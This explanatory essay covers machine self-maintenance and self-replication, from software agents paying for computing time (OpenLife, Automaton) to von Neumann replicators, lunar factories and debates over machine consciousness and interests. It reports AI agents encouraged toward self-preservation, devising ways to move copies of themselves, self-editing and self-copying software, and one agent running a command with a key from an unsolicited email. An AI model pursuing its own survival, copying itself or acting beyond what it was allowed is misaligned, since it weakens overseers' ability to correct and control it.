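A group of these robots also could not survive for long by taking bars from one another. Ten robots made of six bars each have 60 bars between them. As bars wear out, some robots could replace theirs with good ones from the others, but the total number of good bars would keep falling. Once fewer than six remained, there would not be enough for one complete robot. Animals that eat other animals avoid this problem because plants keep adding new food from sunlight, air and soil, whereas the robots need people to supply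 new bars.

None of these robots makes replacement parts. A robot that did would need tools, raw materials and a way to maintain the tools, which would make it something like a small factory that builds itself.

### Six agents and one customer

A machine that can't make what it needs might be able to buy it. In some of McFarland and Spier's cycles, the robot earns money by working and then pays for its fuel. Much as before, the robot survives only if its income covers its costs over time and its savings last through any gaps.

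Software agents seem well placed to pay for themselves, because they mostly need computing time, which is sold online. *OpenLife* tested this with six agents over about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026, and the agents kept running afterward. Each consisted of a language model and programs that gave it a memory, activated it at intervals and suggested things to do. Two used Anthropic's Claude, two Google's Gemini, one OpenAI's GPT and one a model that ran locally. The agents could write code, post online, talk to one another and try to sell things.

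The researchers gave the agents no job beyond staying in operation. Each call to a language model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The agents began with a balance of $600, but none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with $15 a day, which they called a basic income.

An agent called sami then compiled its essays into a book and published it on a payment platform. In mid-June, on the 85th day, a stranger bought a copy for $5, which sami noticed about a day later. *OpenLife* reports no other income that an agent earned on its own. The sale was worth eight hours of the $15 daily allowance, so replacing the allowance would have taken three sales a day. *OpenLife* doesn't specify whether each agent received $15 or all six shared it. If they shared it equally, the sale would have covered two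 days for sami alone.

The agents struggled partly because websites are designed for human users, who have to provide phone numbers and solve puzzles meant to keep programs out. Some ways to make money were closed to the agents, and when they posted in bulk, hardly anyone responded. One critic dismissed the posts as "slop".

The agents also spent money badly, at least at first. Sami woke every five minutes, and dozens of times a night it spent a few cents waking up only to go back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents choose their own. An agent that sleeps longer to save money contributes to its own upkeep, just as it would by earning the same amount.

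The memory system, which the researchers designed, also lowered costs. In a small test of twelve questions about sami's past, OpenLife's memory search used about 700 tokens per question, while a method that read through an index of everything used about 20,000. A judge that did not know which method produced each answer rated OpenLife's answers slightly more relevant.

The researchers also intervened in the agents' motives. The software they started with included instructions that each agent was a personal assistant with no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April they replaced these instructions with a description of the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels in the agents' records of past conversations from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Afterwards, the agents did far more on their own initiative. The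 researchers made other changes during the run and say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that arose by itself.

The agents' interest in surviving is therefore weak evidence about language models, because the new instructions encouraged it and the agents could also learn about the project online. This matters less for whether they could support themselves. If anything, the encouragement should have helped, and they still couldn't pay their bills.

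People also did much of the practical upkeep. They opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and built tools that the agents asked for. A seventh agent applied code changes under human supervision. *OpenLife* acknowledges this help and argues that it partly stood in for an online environment suited to agents, which doesn't exist yet. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the $15 a day still understates what the agents cost because it leaves out the researchers' work.

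Some of what the agents learned would be useful to any machine that has to look after itself. An agent called liv received an access key in an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. No serious harm resulted, but afterwards the agents kept a record of how far they trusted each contact. When one agent discovered that a marketplace for small jobs was a scam, it warned the others. They also devised a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if the group agreed that its computer had failed.

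Other activities earned nothing, but their results are interesting as artificial life. An agent called uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and several agents made websites. Each agent's self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart from the others' until the middle of May and stayed fairly distinct after that.

*OpenLife* concludes that a language model can be good at solving a problem somebody gives it and much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep itself going. The results fit this, but six agents and one sale are too few to tell how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to websites that blocked them. Stronger models have come out since, so a repeat might go differently.

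### Automaton

In February 2026, shortly before the OpenLife experiment started, Sigil Wen announced what he called the first AI able to pay for itself, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement. The software, Automaton, comes from his project Conway. When somebody starts an Automaton, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and gets an access key for computing services. It then follows its creator's instructions and can edit most of its own code.

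Conway Research's *Automaton* describes an agent whose behaviour depends on its bank balance. With plenty of money, it uses one of the best language models available and wakes often. As the money runs down, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks that can wait. Near zero, it does as little as possible except look for income, and at zero it stops. This is a sensible way to manage a budget, and it resembles a robot tortoise whose behaviour changed as its battery ran down.

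An Automaton still relies heavily on people. Its computers belong to Conway Cloud, for which Wen said he had bought more servers. It uses AI models made by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A person starts it, names it and writes its first instructions. The software also includes a command that lets the creator add money to its balance, so an Automaton that earns nothing can keep running. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, written the week the project attracted attention, noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver its services at a meaningful scale.

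Buterin replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong." According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, one of his objections was that a system running on OpenAI and Anthropic infrastructure is not sovereign, and that calling it sovereign encourages people to ignore whom they are trusting. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* also notes that giving an agent a wallet doesn't decentralise the model it runs on.

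Buterin also objected to the aim, because he thought it was bad for the world to lengthen the "feedback distance" between people and AI. Systems that act for longer without human correction may, in his view, pursue the wrong things. In the near term, he expected them to produce slop instead of solving useful problems. Once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, he thought this approach would maximise the risk of an irreversible outcome bad for humanity.

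Wen could answer the complaint about sovereignty by moving Automaton to computers and models that no large company controlled, but this would make the problem of human oversight worse. For now, the companies that supply the models could refuse to serve an Automaton that misbehaved. Buterin can consistently say that Automaton isn't independent and that nobody should want it to be. People who worry mainly about safety have some reason to be glad that Wen's description was exaggerated.

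Automaton's rules forbid it from ever harming people, even if it must die to comply. A language model might not always obey them. Bankless found it somewhat concerning that survival was the design goal, given how far some models go to avoid being turned off, but it also wanted more experiments of this kind in controlled settings.

### Whether buying upkeep counts

Employed people buy nearly all their food, and nobody says this stops them from looking after themselves. Pfeifer and Scheier treat going to a grocery shop or a restaurant as one of the normal ways a human being stays supplied. If earning a wage and buying lunch is self-maintenance for a person, it is hard to see why earning $5 and buying computing time shouldn't be self-maintenance for an agent. Both activities contribute to continued existence, which is all that self-maintenance requires.

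But when a person buys lunch, their own body turns it into new tissue, whereas an Automaton buys the running of its program on a working computer, and the seller does everything else, including replacing any disk that fails. The Automaton does contribute by paying the bill, but that is its only contribution, and it doesn't amount to self-production.

It also matters who decides how to spend the money. A vending machine may take in more than its electricity and repairs cost, but we don't usually say that it maintains itself, because the owner collects the money and could spend it on something else. If the machine could order and pay for its own repairs, it would be partly maintaining itself. Automaton is designed to do this with its wallet. The OpenLife agents could make some of these choices, such as when to save money by waiting, but only within limits the researchers set.

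One way to test whether a system pays for itself is to ask whether its income would stop if it stopped working. If sami had depended on book sales, it would have lost its income when it stopped writing. The $15 daily allowance did not depend on sales. Agents that spent it carefully contributed to their own upkeep, but they did not earn the money. By this test, the book sale counted as self-maintenance in a way the allowance did not, although it paid for only a few hours.

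One objection is that these agents are never really at risk. *Automaton* says of an agent that runs out of money and dies, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." That is true of a robot with a flat battery, since its motors can't turn without energy, but a program with an empty wallet stops because someone wrote a rule that it must, or because a company won't run it for free. People can easily change such a rule, as the OpenLife researchers did when they gave their agents an allowance instead of letting them die.

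The difference is smaller than it looks, because computing time uses physical resources that somebody has to pay for. Human workers also live partly by rules that others could change. A landlord can forgive the rent, and a government can give unemployed people money for food. But a person who gets no food will starve whatever anyone decides. The agent likewise has a physical need for electricity, but it needs $5 in a particular wallet only if the people who supply it insist on payment.

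An agent that can buy from several companies is harder for any one of them to control. An Automaton would gain less from this if all its computers were at Conway Cloud. The OpenLife agent that used a local model did not need a remote company for each model call, but someone still had to maintain the computer it ran on.

Earning money does not bring an agent closer to self-sufficiency. An agent that earns more might even employ more people, since it could afford more electricity, chips and repairs. If everyone died, its savings would be worthless unless other machines could supply what it needed. Those machines would have to make everything that people now make for it, as well as their own replacements.

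## Machines that copy themselves

Machines that make their own replacements are the usual counterexample to the claim that machines are inert. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how such a machine could be organised. Engineers and biologists have since made several things that at least partly copy themselves. People did most of the work before the copying started, and none of these things could keep copying themselves for long without human help.

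### A description used twice

Von Neumann began by asking how living things can have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolve into more complicated ones, when a machine tool is normally more complicated than anything it makes. A machine that makes another needs a complete description of it as well as the means of following that description, so each generation ought to be simpler than the one before.

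To solve the puzzle, von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, the machine has three units. The constructor (A) can build any machine from these parts if it has a description to follow. The copier (B) can duplicate any description, and the controller (C) switches the other two on and off. The machine also carries a description on something like a tape. Copying then takes three steps:

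1. The controller starts the copier, which makes two more copies of the description, so there are now three.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows one copy, using it up, and builds whatever it describes.
3. The controller attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. The original machine keeps the last copy.

If the tape describes a crane, the result is a crane with its own description attached. But the tape can equally well describe a constructor, a copier and a controller. If φ(X) stands for the description of X, then:

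(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two machines, each made up of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

This isn't circular, because von Neumann defined the three units so that they would work with any description before he gave them their own.

The machine has to both follow the description and copy it. If it only followed the description, the new machine would have no tape and could not build anything. A machine that only copied its description would produce tapes but no new machines. The constructor can't build the tape from the description along with everything else, because the description would then have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, list this regress among the common arguments that machines can't reproduce. The copier avoids it by duplicating the tape without interpreting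 it, much as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

A machine could perhaps do without a tape by inspecting itself and copying what it found. Von Neumann thought this would be harder, because a machine's parts connect in all directions, whereas a copier can work along a tape from one end to the other.

A tape also lets offspring inherit changes. If the description changes, the constructor builds the altered machine, and the copier passes on the altered description. Most changes to the description of the three units would make the offspring sterile, but a change to some extra device could persist for generations. According to the university notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann cared more about inherited changes than about copying itself, which he considered trivial because even crystals do it. Cells likewise read genes to make proteins, and before dividing they copy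 all of their DNA, including the parts they never read.

Von Neumann left out where the machine's energy and parts would come from, so his design shows that self-replication is logically possible but not that a machine could get what it needs to maintain itself. He also warned that the problem of self-replication becomes trivial if the parts are too complicated. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to complete a copy of itself.

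### Blocks, cubes, printers and frog cells

The geneticist Lionel Penrose built some of the simplest physical replicators in the 1950s, from specially shaped blocks in a narrow tray. When he shook the tray, loose blocks bumped into one another but didn't join. If he added a pair he had already hooked together, its tilt made neighbouring blocks hook together the same way. A pair hooked the other way round produced pairs like itself. The blocks' shape made this copying possible, but Penrose had to supply the finished blocks, the first pair and the shaking.

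*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot made of four roughly fist-sized cubes. Each cube contained a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. The two halves of a cube could swivel against each other, so the stack could bend over, pick up a new cube and put it down elsewhere. The half-built copy helped build itself. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, the robot copied itself in two and a half minutes, while people restocked cubes at two "feeding" stations and plates in the floor supplied electricity.

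Freitas and Gilbreath quote the mathematician John Kemeny, who wrote in 1955 that an organism can "create a new organism like itself out of inert matter surrounding it". The cube robot, by contrast, was surrounded by cubes that were already working machines. Hod Lipson, who led the work, told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum rather than all-or-nothing. One way to place a machine on that continuum is by how simple its supplies are. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) notes that more complex systems can generally start from simpler parts, or even from raw materials.

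RepRap, a 3D printer that engineers at the University of Bath began developing in 2005, starts from somewhat simpler supplies. It melts plastic thread and lays it down in layers to form parts, including many of its own. For his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells printed a set of the machine's parts and assembled them into a working copy, which then printed one of its own parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were about 4,500 of the printers after two and a half years.

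People supplied the plastic, motors, electronics and metal parts, and assembled every printer. The RepRap project later said that a printer could make 70% of its own parts, and that future versions would print their own circuitry but not their chips. Such percentages depend on what counts as a part. Sells left fasteners out of his analysis, and a machine with a hundred screws would score much lower if each screw counted. The designers intended people to assemble the printers in return for the useful things they make, roughly as bees pollinate Butler's clover in return for nectar.

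*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes replicators made of living tissue. The researchers took cells from frog embryos and let them stick together in clusters of about 3,000. These clusters, known as xenobots, swim by beating tiny hairs. When the researchers put a dozen xenobots in a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells, the xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles. Within about five days, the larger piles became xenobots that could swim and make piles of their own.

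The process soon died out, so the researchers used a computer to search for better parent shapes, and the search produced a C. Parents with this shape had four generations of descendants, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*. But the parents pushed the loose cells into balls, so their offspring didn't inherit the C shape that had made the parents good at gathering cells. The cells' DNA describes a frog, and nothing else in the dish described the C.

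Xenobots come closest to life but start from the most complicated supplies, because each loose frog cell is already a self-producing system. The cells repair themselves, but xenobots don't make new cells, so biologists had to supply more cells for every generation.

The cubes and the printers show that machines, not just living things, can make more of their own kind, under a generous definition of "make". Neither shows that machines can keep running after people leave. The cube robot, for example, would have run out of cubes within minutes without someone to supply them.

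### A factory for the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team sponsored by NASA designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and use lunar soil as its raw material. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the plan. Robots would pave a site and dig up soil. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful materials, other machines would cast and cut these into parts, and assembly robots would put the parts together. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

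After a year of unpacking, the factory would be 120 metres across and could make 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough for a copy of itself. If every copy did the same, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, which the team expected to take twenty calendar years. Freitas and Gilbreath call these figures crude estimates, meant as a proof of principle. They allowed about three tons for the equipment to make electronics, which looks especially optimistic today. A single lithography machine for the most advanced chips weighs well over 100 tons, more than the whole seed, though a lunar factory could work with much cruder chips.

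The team's main concern was closure, or whether the factory could provide all the matter, energy and information it needed to build itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a closure ratio of 90 to 96% was attainable. People on Earth would send the other 4 to 10%, known as "vitamin parts". These are light but hard to make, and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

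The last few per cent are hard to supply partly because some elements are scarce in lunar soil. For all the machines the team considered, processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would provide over 90% of the material. Providing all of it would take 45 kilograms of soil for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a machine with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used. A 100-ton copy would therefore require 4,500 tons of soil with the team's design and nearly 300,000 tons with the industrial mix.

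Parts cause a similar problem. If the factory can't make a bearing, the designers can add a machine that makes bearings, but the factory may not be able to make that machine's parts. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the process ends only if each part requires fewer than one new part on average. Suppose the factory starts with 1,000 parts and each requires half a new one on average. The designers add 500 parts, then 250, then 125, and the total approaches 2,000. If each part requires 0.9 new ones, the total approaches 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the list never ends. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make it quickly enough.

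Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that importing the last 5 to 10% might well be cheaper. That is sensible for a factory with regular deliveries, but without them a high closure ratio can be misleading. Sailors with plenty of food used to die of scurvy because they lacked a few milligrams of vitamin C a day. Turyshev (2026) makes the same point about space settlements in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*. A factory there that makes 99% of its mass locally can still depend completely on the last 1%, such as electronics, seals and catalysts.

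### Ten vital parts

Suppose a machine has ten vital parts that it cannot replace, and it stops for good when any of them fails. Each part fails at random, with a mean life of ten years, so ten of them together fail at an average rate of one a year. The first failure therefore comes after one year on average. If the machine becomes able to replace nine of the parts, only the tenth can stop it in this way, and that failure comes after ten years on average. In general:

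average time to first failure = mean life of a part ÷ number of vital parts the machine cannot replace

| Vital parts it cannot replace | Average time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2 years |
| 2 | 5 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 0 | No limit from this cause |

If a machine has 1,000 vital parts, going from ten irreplaceable parts to one raises its closure ratio from 99% to 99.9% and makes it last ten times as long. Near-complete closure therefore lengthens a machine's life, often by a lot, but only eliminating the last irreplaceable part removes the limit on how long it can run.

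The arithmetic depends on parts failing at random. If every part wore out after exactly ten years, a machine with ten irreplaceable parts would also last ten years, and being able to replace nine of them would not extend its life. A machine with full closure could still run out of ore, be hit by a meteorite or wear out faster than it could rebuild itself.

Spares can make up for much missing closure. Each spare for the last part the machine can't make adds ten years on average, provided it doesn't deteriorate in storage. A hundred light components could keep the machine going for a thousand years, which is effectively indefinite for most purposes. Turyshev therefore suggests stating how long a settlement could last without deliveries instead of calling it "self-sustaining".

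A settlement that can repair parts also needs fewer spares. In Turyshev's example, a settlement has 20 units of a device with a mean life of 30 years and must wait five years for new ones. It should expect three or four failures in that time, and needs eight spares to be over 99% sure of having enough. If it can repair a unit in about five weeks, one spare is enough.

### Closing the loop

Industry on Earth, taken as a whole, already makes every kind of part it uses. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that it also makes the machines that make all other machines. But people do much of the work, so human labour is the outside input that a self-sufficient industry on Earth would have to replace. A factory on the Moon would also have to do without most of Earth's suppliers.

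There are at least two ways to approach full closure. One is to design a small set of machines that can make one another, as the forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes. The other, raised in the discussion of the post, is to put humanoid robots into existing factories and gradually replace the workers who build the robots. The second approach starts with every kind of part available, but it requires closing a far larger loop because ordinary industry uses so many different parts and materials.

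Researchers working on small replicators have made some progress with motors, which RepRap had to buy. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes a motor made entirely of parts produced by various kinds of 3D printing. People assembled it by hand, and it worked poorly because the printed copper coils were not wound densely enough. *3D Printed Control and Actuation for Distributed Manufacturing and Self-Replication* reports a cheap printer that makes motors comparable to commercial ones, along with control elements and a mechanical memory.

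The printed memory holds 1,639 bits per gram. At that density, one megabyte of printing instructions would weigh about 5 kilograms, and a full description of a printer could easily take many megabytes. That is far too heavy for a small machine to carry around and copy. The printed memory does show, however, that a printer can make simple controls without a chip factory.

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) also proposes avoiding chip factories, by using mechanical computers and eighteenth- and nineteenth-century manufacturing methods. Its robots would get 95 to 99% of their material from the asteroid and the rest from a single space probe. The plan claims 100% closure only until the probe's supplies run out, so the robots would still depend on material from outside the asteroid.

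The problem of high-precision parts remains in the more ambitious plans. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that an industry run by machines in space would depend on Earth less and less as it made more of what it needs. The paper identifies no obvious shortage of basic materials, but lists precision supply chains among the main difficulties. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is more optimistic and calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. Nobody has yet demonstrated a machine that turns raw materials into a complete working copy of itself, so this forecast depends on a great deal of engineering that remains to be done.

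Turyshev's figures give a rough idea of how much of an industry's effort would go into staying the same size. He considers a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes of equipment each. It would need about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year to replace what wears out and grow by 1% annually. Making all of it on site would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, so about 40% of the power would go into making equipment.

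About 5% of that equipment, or 1,500 tonnes, wears out each year. If the settlement could make every kind of part but only 1,000 tonnes of equipment a year, its stock would still shrink. An AI population's stock of chips would shrink in much the same way if chips wore out faster than it could make them.

### Copying without upkeep

Self-replication and self-maintenance can each exist without the other. A mule maintains its own body for decades but cannot reproduce. An ordinary computer virus spreads copies of itself to other files or computers but does not repair anything, including damaged copies of itself.

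In a population of machines, replication can replace repair. A cube robot that broke down after an hour could already have made 24 copies, so breakdowns would hardly have threatened the population as long as people kept restocking the cubes.

But copying can also shorten a population's life if it uses up something the machines can't make. Suppose a factory can make everything it needs except one kind of chip, and it has 64 of them, including the one it is using. Each chip lasts ten years on average in use and doesn't age in storage. If the factory never copies itself, it can use the chips one after another and run for 640 years on average. If the number of factories doubles every year, all the chips will be in use after about six years. After that, each chip failure shuts a factory for good, and about half the factories will be gone within another seven years.

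An industry could also become self-sufficient without copying itself, as long as it could replace what wears out. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) proposes sending simple machines into space to build a second generation, which would be cruder than the first because it used poor local materials. Later generations would improve until they needed nothing from Earth. Each generation could build something more advanced than itself, so the system might reach full closure without being a self-replicator.

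### Copies of a program

AI models have copied themselves to other computers in tests. This is self-replication of a kind, but it leaves out most of von Neumann's machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a file depends on an operating system outside the file, just as photocopying a page depends on a machine that isn't on the page. A program is more like von Neumann's tape, which the computer copies without building another computer to run it.

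Xie built Dalek, the program that repairs its own missing parts, around von Neumann's design. Dalek has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of itself. A language model can add new abilities to the description, and Dalek's descendants inherit them. As software, Dalek is much closer to von Neumann's machine than a copied file is, but every descendant needs a host computer, which Dalek does not build or repair.

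*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, software that uses Bitcoin to rent a commercial server for each new copy of itself. As with Automaton, the companies that own the servers still maintain them, so each copy adds to the hardware that people have to look after.

Copying does protect a program against the loss of any one computer. Suppose the electricity stays on, nobody replaces broken computers, and each computer fails at random after six years on average. If there are n copies on separate computers, the average time until the last one fails is:

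6 years × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

One copy of the program lasts 6 years on average. With 1,000 copies, the last survives for about 45 years, and with 10,000 it survives for about 59. Having ten times as many copies adds only about 14 years because copying the program doesn't slow the rate at which the computers fail. To last much longer, the program would need a supply of new computers.

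## Whether self-maintenance gives a machine experience or interests

Copying a program onto many computers helps it last, but it isn't obvious that lasting is good for the program. Jonas thought a living thing is concerned for itself in a way that a car is not, because it has to keep itself going. If he was right, and the same holds for machines, a machine that maintained itself would have something at stake, and people might owe it some consideration.

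People who connect self-maintenance with experience or interests may be making either of two claims. The first is that only things that maintain themselves can be conscious. The second is that anything that maintains itself has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it even if it feels nothing. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could think that only living things are conscious and still deny that anything is good or bad for a bacterium. It is also consistent to think that bacteria have interests and that an ordinary computer, which does almost nothing to maintain itself, might be conscious.

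### From staying alive to feeling

Seth defends a version of the first claim. He calls something conscious if it feels like something to be it, as it probably does to be a bat and probably doesn't to be a stone. His view, biological naturalism, is that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. So even if he is right, a machine could maintain itself perfectly without feeling anything.

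Seth's argument starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't match. He thinks that we experience the guess rather than the signals. The brain also predicts the state of the body, and these predictions work more like targets. If it predicts a temperature of 37°C and the body is colder, it can remove the mismatch by making the body shiver. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision mostly shows us what is there.

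Seth then turns from bodies to cells. Neurons also have to stay alive, and some of their apparently spontaneous firing may prevent damaging chemicals from building up. If so, the same firing can both send a signal and help maintain the cell. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware, but nobody has found such a division in the brain. Cells also produce themselves, which computers don't. Seth connects these points through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory in which resisting decay and reducing prediction errors are closely related, and perhaps the same process.

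He concludes that a conscious AI would have to be a living AI, though not necessarily a carbon-based one. He admits that researchers still dispute the free energy principle and that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". A later essay of his on the subject won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for English-language work (Gardels, 2026, *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*).

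Seth's argument is most persuasive where it connects feelings with regulating a body, but a machine doesn't need to produce itself to regulate its body. Seth accepts that a robot could have real homeostasis, which means keeping its internal conditions within safe limits, and lack only self-production. His case against conscious robots therefore depends on the later steps, about cells and free energy, where the connection with experience is harder to see. A neuron that fires to clear harmful chemicals would be difficult to copy in silicon, but that doesn't show that clearing the chemicals contributes to feeling.

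According to Seth, the biochemist Nick Lane thinks that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, which its metabolism maintains, gives the bacterium information about its own condition and could be a physical basis for feeling. That would tie feeling directly to metabolism, but it is still a hypothesis.

Some of Seth's allies doubt the later steps of his argument. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a commentary on Seth's article, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological approach but thinks extending predictive processing beyond perception is probably a mistake.

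### Whether consciousness requires self-production

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Schwitzgebel gives two replies to Seth. The first is that he sees no reason why consciousness should require self-production. He doesn't develop this reply in that paper, but *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism and explains what defenders of each would have to prove.

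One kind of argument against computer consciousness is that living material gives animals some ability that consciousness requires and that computers could never match. If frogs are conscious, a defender of this argument has to show that no ordinary computer could ever do what a frog does. That seems unlikely, given how much computers can already do.

On the other kind of view, a computer could match the frog in all these abilities and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material. Schwitzgebel objects that intelligent aliens may well have evolved in many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only ours supported consciousness. This view also separates consciousness from everything it seems to do for us, such as helping us learn and plan. He doesn't think either kind of view can be ruled out. A commenter on the essay found it hard to assign Seth to either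 kind, because Seth doesn't say exactly why self-production would matter psychologically.

Schwitzgebel also replies that machines could have self-production. His robot that orders its own spare parts doesn't have it, but a group of machines that included and maintained the parts factory would. If Seth is right, such a group would meet one condition for consciousness, but it would be unclear whether it met the others.

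Another commenter, who had heard Seth speak, suggested an objection to this reply. Part of what a human cell does is maintain a human cell. A silicon system that maintained itself would be maintaining something else, so it wouldn't be doing the same thing in a different material. But the commenter thinks this shows only that the machine's consciousness would be very different from ours, as a bat's probably is.

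In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner suggests that engineers could soon build many of the properties Seth discusses into AI, perhaps including self-maintenance. If biological naturalists name a specific property as the requirement for life, a machine may acquire it and count as alive, but if they keep choosing whatever machines currently lack, they will have to change their criterion each time engineers make progress. Seth can take the first option, since he already allows for living AI, but then his argument against machine consciousness applies only to machines built roughly as they are today.

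Kleiner suggests that he could avoid the problem by instead defining biological naturalism as the view that no single formal description fits everything that is conscious. If building a machine requires a formal description of it, then no machine could be conscious by virtue of its design. This would rule out self-maintaining machines too, so self-maintenance would no longer be relevant. Other commentators reject the whole project of restricting what consciousness could be made of. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits.

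### Robots with something to lose

Some researchers accept that feelings come from looking after a body and want to give robots a body to look after. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself by keeping its internal conditions within safe limits. They would draw on soft robotics, which uses flexible materials to build robots. These materials presumably give a robot a body that it can sense in detail and has to protect.

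They expect such robots to cope better with changing surroundings and to have "equivalents to feeling". According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they say present robots lack feelings because nobody designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. In a later interview, Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio said conscious robots would need "a bit of vulnerability". He thought a computer that could regulate itself and sense when something was wrong would be on the way to having feelings.

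Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, turns similar ideas into a design for software. The machine tracks variables such as its energy, temperature and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range, and pays a cost for leaving the range:

reward = reward for the task − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

The number λ sets how much the machine's own condition counts against its work. Suppose a robot's battery should stay above 30%, with a penalty of one point for each percentage point below that. A job is worth 8 points but would leave the battery at 20%, a penalty of 10. If λ is 1, the job scores −2, and the robot does better to skip it and recharge. If λ is 0.5, the job scores 3, and the robot does the job.

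Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting a penalty for internal trouble from a machine's task reward may stop success at the task from making up for serious trouble. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this, because a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed penalty. In the design, the machine's condition also affects how much it experiments. When its battery is low, for example, it could stick to methods it knows or search more widely for a charger.

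Unlike Man and Damasio, Candia-Rivera says explicitly that none of this implies subjective experience. That caution seems right, because a programmer could easily add the formula to a robot vacuum, and few people would conclude that the vacuum had begun to feel hunger. If vulnerability does produce feeling, it must do so through more than a penalty in a formula, and Man and Damasio don't yet identify what else is needed.

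A robot's goal of self-preservation might be its own even though its designers put it there. Evolution put a similar goal in us, and we don't usually think that makes it any less ours.

### What is good for a weed

The claim that self-maintenance is enough for interests comes largely from environmental ethics. Biocentrists hold that every living thing, including plants and fungi, deserves moral consideration for its own sake because it has a good of its own. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, traces the usual reasoning to writers such as Kenneth Goodpaster, who appealed to plants' tendencies to maintain and heal themselves. A tree's roots take up the water it needs to survive, so watering is good for the tree and acid is bad for it, whatever anyone wants from the tree. Dunnington, in a review of John Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, gives the example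 of weed killer, which is good for us but bad for weeds.

Opponents such as Peter Singer reply that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests. Biocentrists answer that having an interest in something is different from taking an interest in it. A person can have an interest in getting a vitamin they have never heard of. It is less clear that this example shows a weed has interests, because the person would feel the effects of going without the vitamin.

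Basl and Ronald Sandler accept that things can be good for a weed, but argue that the best explanation of this applies to artefacts too. On their explanation, a thing's ends come from selection. The heart's end is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. But people also select things. A corkscrew has a spiral because somebody chose a shape that would pull corks. If selection gives a thing ends, and achieving them is good for it, then some things are good for a corkscrew.

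Moosavi explains that Basl and Sandler consider two senses in which the corkscrew's ends might really be ours. One is that our intentions explain why it has them, but a daughter's ambition to be a doctor is still hers even if her parents' intentions help explain it. The other is that the corkscrew exists for our use, but drought is still bad for wheat, which farmers bred for our use. Synthetic organisms are both artefacts and living things, which makes the two even harder to separate. Basl says in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that these organisms force us to reconsider the dogma that only organisms have interests that deserve moral consideration.

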